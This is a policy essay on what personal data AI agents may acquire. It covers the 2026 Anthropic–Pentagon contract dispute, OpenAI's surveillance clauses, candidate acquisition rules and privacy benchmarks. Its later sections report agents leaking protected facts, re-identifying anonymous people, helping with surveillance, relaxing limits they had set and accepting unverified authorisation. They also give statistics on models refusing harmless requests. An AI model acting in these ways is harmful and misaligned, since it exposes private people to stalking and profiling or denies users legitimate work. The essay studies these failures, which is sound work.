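Training can affect cases that a usage policy misses, because a model can decline a request before any customer has broken a rule. Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models using a new constitution, published in January 2026, which lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values that Claude should weigh. The model has to judge each case because privacy is not one of the constitution's few absolute limits, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons. That is hard when a journalist checking who owns a house and a stalker looking for its owner may type the same words.

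Versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, from 2025 told models to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about people, such as a private person's home address, even if the details were online. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation, explaining that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. Relying on judgement should help with unusual requests, but it makes a model's response to a particular request harder for outsiders to predict.

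Governments may get models that behave differently. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and under its usage policy the company can agree to tailored restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI must approve any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use, and it can grant exceptions to its usual rules. The contract therefore matters more than the public policy for the agencies that buy the most revealing data.

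### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic insisted that its models not be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

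Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until the end of that week to accept the wording. He threatened to end the contract and to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry.

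The Pentagon argued that the surveillance restriction was unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was already illegal, and wanted only to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials also argued that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI can assemble this scattered data into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Where such surveillance was legal, he argued, it was because the law had not kept up with the technology.

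Axios reported that the Pentagon's final offer would have required Anthropic to allow the analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. If so, the disagreement was substantive, because the Pentagon could promise not to break the law and still do what Amodei wanted to prevent.

On 27 February President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. The Pentagon formally confirmed the designation in early March. According to The Intercept (2026), Anthropic said the talks had failed because it could not write both prohibitions into the contract.

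Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes with different routes for appeal. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation and the President's order. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and observed that a department worried about Claude could have stopped using it. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and set a hearing for May.

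These rulings were about how the government treated a supplier. Lin did not have to decide whether an agency may lawfully run an AI model on purchased data, and a final victory for Anthropic would not settle that question either.

### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the Pentagon's new name, claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. OpenAI ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

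OpenAI's first published wording allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Critics objected that almost any internal procedure could count as a constraint. According to EFF, early reports showed that ChatGPT uninstalls rose nearly 300% after the announcement. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter opposing the Pentagon's demands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the initial agreement had been "opportunistic and sloppy".

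On 3 March Altman posted additions to the contract. The first barred the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second said the Pentagon understood this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired" personal information. Townhall also quotes Altman as saying that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would not use the services unless the parties modified the contract.

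On paper, the second clause is stricter than federal law, because no federal statute stops the Pentagon from buying Americans' location data. But the clause's wording has several weaknesses.

- *"Intentionally" and "deliberate".* Suppose an analyst asks an agent to find arms smugglers in a location file that covers a whole region. The agent's report includes several Americans. The Pentagon could say that it had not set out to track them, much as intelligence agencies say of the Americans' messages they collect under Section 702.
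- *"Consistent with applicable laws".* EFF argues that the government has long read those laws to permit a great deal of surveillance. If the opening words limit the promise that follows them, OpenAI has gained little.
- *"U.S. persons and nationals".* This leaves out many people who live in the country, such as someone with a student or work visa.
- *Enforcement.* OpenAI has published extracts, not the whole contract, so outsiders cannot check how the clauses fit together. The company says that it runs the models in its own cloud, keeps control of its safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. These measures might reveal an obvious breach. They would reveal less about why an agency was asking a question or where it had obtained the data.

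The exclusion of intelligence agencies from OpenAI's Pentagon contract could matter more than the wording, since the NSA has admitted buying Americans' internet records, but the scope of the exclusion is not entirely clear. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) explains that intelligence work generally falls under Title 50 of the US Code, including some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, had told him the contract did not cover Title 50 work. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it used purchased phone location data, so the effect of the exclusion may depend largely on which legal authority the agency cites for a task.

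OpenAI has since published general principles for such work, which it says also apply to its existing work for the Pentagon. They define domestic surveillance to include surveillance of anyone within a government's jurisdiction, which would protect the visa holder. But OpenAI opposes only "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" and a few specific abuses, such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights, or inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them.

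The agency's use of an agent to find the nurse behind the protests would be neither unauthorised nor wholly unconstrained if its lawyers had approved the purchase and a supervisor had approved the search. The agent did infer her politics, but the principles ban such inferences only if the agency uses them against her. Putting her on a watchlist for protesting would break the principles, but merely keeping the report might not.

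### The agreements of May 2026

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), but not Anthropic.

The companies did not publish their terms. In late April The Information had reported that Google's classified agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly also included a statement that Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of intent is weaker than a prohibition, and Google would find it hard to enforce without a veto.

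With eight suppliers, the Pentagon depends less on any one company's conditions. If OpenAI refused a task because it involved bought data, the department could try another model on the same network. The department therefore has little reason to accept strict terms from any supplier.

Agencies have also gained access to models through other companies. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that in 2023, when OpenAI still forbade military use, the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, whose service was not bound by OpenAI's policies. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban the following year. Anthropic's current policy expressly covers customers who use Claude through cloud providers.

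### Why "lawful use" settles so little

A promise to use AI only lawfully protects people only as much as the law does. The law gives Americans considerable protection against wiretapping, since government agents generally need a court order to listen to their calls. A contract that repeats this requirement adds little to that protection, though it doesn't weaken it.

Purchased data is different because its use can count as "lawful" under the contract. Suppose a military unit wants to know who regularly gathers outside one of its bases. It buys a location file and asks an AI agent to name the people. Its lawyers approve the task, relying on the broker's consent to the sale, an argument no court has clearly rejected.

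The people outside the base cannot challenge the search because they probably never learn of it. The supplier is also poorly placed to object. If it doubts the lawyers' reading, it has to persuade its customer, without having seen the legal advice, that the customer is breaking the law.

Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal could be sincere without ruling out the project, because "mass surveillance" has no single legal definition. A general may take it to mean reading everyone's messages, while Amodei's description included buying records of everyone's movements.

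*Chatrie* weakened the lawyers' argument four months after the dispute. If courts extend the decision to purchases, every "lawful use" clause will become stricter without anyone renegotiating it. The clauses will also become looser if Congress or a court loosens the rules. OpenAI says its contract guards against this by referring to surveillance laws and policies as they stood when it signed. That would help if those laws were later repealed, but in March 2026 they allowed most of the purchases described in this example.

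### Who should set the limit?

Amodei has said that in the long run Congress should set these limits. He defended Anthropic's restrictions as a stopgap, needed because the technology was moving faster than legislators. EFF trusts neither the Pentagon nor the companies to protect people's privacy. It welcomed Anthropic's refusal but warned that privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful executives.

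The companies' own records support that warning. OpenAI abandoned its ban on military use within a few years. In the October revision of its policy, Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised appeals to voters, as Cornelißen notes, and replaced it with rules aimed at deception. There may be good reasons for both changes, but each company could act without asking the people whose data was at stake.

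The opposing view is that private suppliers should not overrule elected governments. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks with Anthropic, said that at some point people have to trust their military to do the right thing. OpenAI argues more carefully in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI, and that decisions about intrusions on privacy belong to governments that act within the rule of law.

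The argument that AI companies should defer to elected legislatures is persuasive about weapons and budgets, where Congress votes on the money and holds hearings on the results, but less so about bought data. Congress has never passed a law authorising the Pentagon to buy Americans' location histories. Agency lawyers concluded, mostly in private, that it could. In 2024 the House voted to ban such purchases by police and intelligence agencies. A company that refuses to help with the purchases is therefore not defying any decision by an elected legislature.

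Anthropic's refusal also did not stop the government from acting, because the Pentagon had another supplier the same evening. The objection would be much stronger if the few companies that make the best models all adopted the same restrictions. An agency would then have no comparable supplier, and the companies' shared policy would work like a law that nobody had voted for. The May agreements suggest that this is unlikely and that one company's restriction will not protect the public for long.

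OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* proposes strengthening the public bodies that supervise agencies. It argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that work at machine speed, and that oversight bodies need AI too. AI would help an inspector general check thousands of an agent's queries against the agency's rules, but it would not make those rules stricter, and ODNI's policy on purchased data lets agencies choose most of their own safeguards.

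The argument about elected governments does not apply to private customers. When Anthropic forbids a landlord to use its models to identify the woman behind a forum account so that he can harass her, it does not override any democratic decision, and American law gives her little other protection.

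## What should developers let their agents acquire?

Developers should let agents look up most single facts about people, but require a good reason before an agent locates or profiles a private person or identifies the person behind an unnamed record. An agent working for a government should not buy data that the government would need a warrant to demand. The main usage policies restrict what customers do with personal data but don't mention buying it, so developers would have to write most of these rules themselves. In tests from 2026, models followed privacy rules unevenly, which is a reason to enforce the rules partly through ordinary software instead of relying only on the model's judgement.

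### Six possible rules

The simplest option is a *lawful-data rule*, under which an agent may acquire anything its user may lawfully acquire. Legislatures and courts would set the limits instead of a software company, and customers could predict what the agent would do. The drawback is that American law permits a lot. Most brokers may sell the nurse's location trail to other American companies, so the rule would let those companies' agents buy it.

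A *warrant rule* would apply only to governments. An agent working for a public agency or its contractor could not buy records that the agency would need a warrant to demand from a company. Since *Chatrie*, those include phone location history. Police could still get the records with a warrant. The developer would not rely on Kerr's consent argument, but would not have to decide whether it is right. Some records are harder to classify. Federal judges in Oklahoma and Alabama disagree about number plate cameras, so the developer would have to pick a default.

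Developers could instead set limits based on the data's origin. Under a *source rule*, an agent could not acquire stolen records, records obtained by deceiving the people they describe, or especially sensitive kinds such as health data and precise location. A user can lie about why they want a record, but cannot change how the seller got it. Paying for stolen data also encourages more theft. But tracing a record through a chain of brokers is difficult even for an intelligence agency, and an agent buying a $5 report has far less power to make the seller reveal the data's source.

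A *purpose rule* would consider why the user wants the data and whom it concerns. A list of permitted sources isn't enough, because a parcel company and a stalker could get the same home address from the same source, and only the stalker's use is dangerous. US law already restricts access to credit reports and driver records by purpose. The rule would also consider whom the data concerns because an official's conduct in office is open to scrutiny in a way that a nurse's private life is not, and someone with a court protection order needs more care than either.

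Under a *profile rule*, an agent could answer single questions about a person but could not compile a dossier or identify someone who is anonymous. The rule aims to stop agents from combining clues to re-identify people, and it would leave most everyday uses alone. Its weakness is that a stalker may need only one fact, which the agent could still provide.

Finally, an *approval rule* would require a person to approve each purchase and each formal statement the agent makes to get data. The agent would also record the seller, the date and the stated purpose. Under this rule, the landlord in Savannah would have seen the promise his agent made for him, and someone else could have used the record to check it later.

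### Contextual integrity

To choose among these rules, a developer needs an account of what makes acquiring a fact wrong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed one in 2004, called contextual integrity. In her view, privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. When a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem, the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer would violate the norms of medical care.

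Computer scientists have turned the theory into a checklist. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026), which tests an AI model as a judge of messages between agents, divides each judgement into five parts:

- the person the information is about
- the kind of information
- the sender
- the recipient
- the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves.

The nurse's phone sends her location to a weather company so that she can get a forecast. If a broker later sells that location to her landlord, the person and the information are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed. The theory explains how someone can be wronged by the use of a record that was never secret. It also shows that several of the candidate rules cover only part of the problem. The source rule covers how the sender got the data, and the purpose rule covers the recipient and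 the terms.

One objection is that some norms deserve to be broken. A county official and a builder may expect each other to keep quiet about a land deal, but a reporter has good reason to expose it. Nissenbaum's theory favours existing norms by default, but allows a new practice to override them if it better serves the values of the setting. Someone still has to judge whether it does, and there are few settled norms about what a software agent may collect.

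People also disagree about norms, which makes it hard to test models on them. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents pass information to the wrong people. An AI model judged each item from three standpoints, ranging from strict to unconcerned about privacy, and the test kept only items that all three agreed would be wrong to share. That makes the scoring more reliable but leaves out the disputed cases, which a developer's rule has to settle. Other researchers take their norms from statutes, according to the survey in *MPCI-Bench* (2026). That works for American medical records but helps little with forum posts, which US privacy statutes rarely cover.

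### The rules on seven requests

Suppose an agent receives these requests:

- A reporter wants a county official's property deeds, company filings and public posts, to check whether he voted for contracts that benefited him.
- A man wants the current address of a former partner who has stopped answering his messages.
- A landlord wants to know whether an applicant would be a good tenant. The agent could buy a proper screening report, buy a people-search report, or look for the applicant's posts under a false name.
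- A bank wants to know whether a loan applicant's name, address, phone number and employer belong to one real person.
- A police force wants a broker's data on phones near a burglary.
- A researcher wants to name people in a published dataset, to test whether the publisher removed enough detail.
- A woman wants to know what brokers and people-search sites hold about her.

The table shows what the agent would do under each rule alone. "Part" means it would carry out some of the request, and a dash means the rule does not apply.

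| Request | Lawful data | Warrant | Source | Purpose | Profile | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Former partner | Yes | – | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Landlord | Part | – | Part | Part | Part | Yes |
| Bank | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Police | Yes | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Researcher | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Own records | Yes | – | Part | Yes | No | Yes |

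The approval rule stops nothing on its own, because the man looking for his former partner would approve his own purchase. The lawful-data rule restrains only the landlord, since credit reporting law steers him towards a proper screening report.

The profile rule does worst. It blocks the reporter, the bank, the researcher and the woman checking her own records, because each of their tasks consists of combining records or naming someone. Yet it lets the man get the address, because that takes a single lookup. It would let the police get a list of phones but not the owners' names, much like the first step of the warrant in *Chatrie*.

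The purpose rule gives a sensible result for every private request, but it lets the police buy the data, since solving a burglary is a good purpose. The warrant rule covers that case. Together, the two rules would handle all seven requests reasonably well if everyone told the truth.

Requests to find a former partner are the hardest case, because some people have good reasons to ask. A parent may need to serve divorce papers or claim child support, and a woman who fled a violent man may want to know whether he has moved nearby. The agent cannot reliably tell these people from a stalker. It can explain how a court, a lawyer or a child support agency can reach the former partner without revealing the address to the person asking. That would serve most honest users, though more slowly. It would be least useful to the woman who wants to know whether the man she fled lives nearby.

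The researcher's case shows that a rule based on purpose need not rely only on the user's stated purpose. Wen and Li had their university's ethics board review their project, told Anthropic about the matches they had found in its interviews, and withheld the names. They also withheld their invented interviews, because those describe real people. Lermen and colleagues kept their agent and its exact instructions private to prevent misuse. A developer could ask for precautions like these, which are harder to fake than a claim to be doing research.

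### Do models refuse?

Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Vincent gave ChatGPT 55 plain requests for help with surveillance, and it gave substantive help with 33 (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, 2026). They chose the requests to show the range of possible answers, so the result does not estimate how often ChatGPT would help a typical user. Some of the requests could also have been ordinary technical work. OpenAI has released newer models since.

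Agents also help when asked to find a particular person. Ko and colleagues gave agents a customer's number and asked them to find the same customer in a table without names. Agents running Claude 4.5 succeeded 98% of the time on average, and those running GPT-5 85%. An instruction to protect privacy cut both figures to 3% or less.

That instruction lowered Claude 4.5's score for completing the user's task from 0.99 to 0.45, but GPT-5's only from 0.87 to 0.82. In one request, a shop suspected a customer of posting anonymous reviews to raise a product's rating. The bank's problem is similar, so a model that refused all such matching would be of little use to a fraud team.

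Wen and Li tried a similar instruction on 12 combinations of model and settings. The average share of people correctly identified fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but the effect varied widely. One setup named nobody in 143 interviews, and another still named someone in 139.

In 37% of the answers that withheld a person's name, the agent had already retrieved it, and 58% of them still described the person in some detail. A rule against identifying people therefore has to cover the search as well as the answer. Otherwise the name may remain in the agent's log, where anyone with access can read it.

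Anthropic tests its models specifically on tracking and surveillance. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model handled long conversations on the subject worse than the earlier Mythos 5 when tested without the instructions Anthropic adds in its own app. Those instructions improved the results. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic reported progress on the first problem with Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, which tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation.

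### How good is their privacy judgement?

Guo and colleagues gave 12 agents 936 office tasks in simulated email, calendars, documents and other applications. Each task could be completed without revealing protected facts. The share of tasks in which an agent sent a protected fact to the wrong person ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra passed a sensitive background-check record to the hiring manager.

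These rates overstate the problem in everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something. They also did not tell the agents which facts to protect. The test measures what agents disclose, not what they choose to acquire, but it is still useful evidence of whether models recognise where information belongs.

Agents protected obvious secrets best. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This pattern does not match the risk of re-identification, because details that look trivial, such as the nurse's greyhound and her half marathon, help an agent to name her.

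Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found that 12 of 15 leading agents failed more than half of their privacy scenarios, and that some of the agents best at completing tasks were among the leakiest. Developers therefore cannot expect the problem to disappear as agents become more capable. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) cites earlier research in which models described privacy norms correctly and then broke them while carrying out instructions, so asking a model whether it understands a rule is a weak test of whether it will follow it.

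The software that runs the model also affects how often it leaks. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in another agent program, OpenClaw. When each task was repeated five times, the share with at least one leak rose to 46.0% in Claude Code and 58.0% in OpenClaw. A landlord who runs an agent on every applicant similarly gives it many chances to make a mistake.

### How often do harmless requests fail?

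Developers could make models refuse more requests, but the models would then refuse more harmless ones too. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models and found a strong link between their safety scores and their tendency to refuse harmless requests.

The measured rate at which models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test prompts. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of its harmless test requests when developers used the model directly, and 0.34% in the company's app. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on an older set of harmless prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% on a newer set designed to be difficult.

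It also separates refusals by the model from blocks by other software. On another difficult set, a filter run by the provider blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Anthropic's near-zero figures for Fable 5.1 exclude such filters, so customers may see more refusals than those figures suggest. None of these tests measured privacy requests separately, and nobody appears to have published how often models refuse requests from reporters, fraud teams or people looking for their own records.

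Purchases are easier to control than conversations because a payment is a single event that ordinary software can detect and hold until a person approves it. A developer can also supply police with agents that have no access to data broker accounts, so no model has to judge whether a purchase is acceptable. Scraping and joining records are harder to control this way, because opening one more web page looks much the same whether the agent is checking a fact or building a dossier.

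### Other tools, false purposes and sensitive logs

A developer's refusal has little effect when the data is easy to get elsewhere. If an assistant will not find the former partner's address, the man can buy a people-search report in a few minutes. The delay might matter to someone acting on impulse, but there is no good evidence either way. Refusal matters more when the agent would have to combine information from several sources, since an ordinary people-search site does not read a forum and work out who wrote a post.

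A developer's rules offer less protection when anyone can download the model, because someone with enough technical skill can run a private copy and remove its safeguards. Two of the five most accurate setups in Wen and Li's experiment ran such models. Such rules can make casual misuse harder without stopping a determined investigator.

Users can also lie about their purposes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Credit reporting companies face the same problem, and the law requires them to check their customers' identities as well as their stated purposes. AI developers could do the same. Anthropic already vets organisations that want fewer restrictions on its models for life sciences work, and it could vet banks and tenant-screening firms similarly.

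Vetting works poorly for reporters because the United States does not license journalists, and a company that kept a list of approved ones would have power over the press. The rule for reporters should depend more on whose records they want. An agent can check whether that person holds public office and whether the records concern official conduct, regardless of who is asking.

A user might also split a forbidden project into many requests that each look harmless. To notice this, a developer would have to review the account's activity as a whole, which means keeping more records of it.

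Those records are themselves sensitive. A log of what an agent looked up reveals the user's suspicions and names people who may have done nothing wrong. A reporter's log could expose her sources, and police could seek it from the developer. A central store of these logs would also attract hackers. To reduce these risks, the agent could record the seller, the date, the kind of data and the stated purpose, but not the contents, and delete the record after a fixed time. But if the log omits the nurse's name, she cannot use it to find out who looked her up.

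### What is worth keeping

The lawful-data rule is worth keeping only as a minimum standard. It barely burdens honest users, and it would stop an agent from obtaining a credit report for someone with no permitted reason to have one.

The case for the warrant rule is stronger, because a developer can apply it without guessing anyone's motives. The rule should also cover searches of data that an agency has already bought, so that an officer can't avoid it by buying the file and handing it to the agent. It should include an exception for emergencies, as the Supreme Court did for cell tower records in *Carpenter*. The rule would hinder investigations that begin with bought data, before police have enough evidence for a warrant. A developer that adopts it when others don't may also lose government work to a competitor, as Anthropic did.

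The source rule works in a narrower form. An agent should not pay for data that it or its user has reason to think someone stole or got by deception. A ban on reading such data would go too far, since reporters sometimes receive leaked documents that matter to the public. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call, because he had played no part in the interception. A ban on all sensitive data would also be a mistake, because it would prevent the woman in the last request from finding out that a broker was selling her health information.

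The purpose rule is necessary even though some users will lie, because no other rule stops the man looking for his former partner. The profile rule fails as a ban but is useful for deciding when to ask for a purpose. An agent could answer most single questions without asking, and require a purpose when a task involves a private person's home or movements, sensitive data, or combining records about someone. People looking for their own records would have to prove who they are, and banks would have to register their fraud checks once. Some honest users would face delays or wrong refusals, and some users who lie would still get the data.

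Developers should require the user's approval before an agent makes a purchase or any statement that has legal or contractual consequences. This would take a landlord a few seconds. A bank that runs thousands of checks could approve a type of purchase in advance, although people who approve things in bulk tend to stop reading them. If a database requires the agent to certify a purpose, the agent should stop and show the user the exact wording, because the user may have to defend the answer in court.
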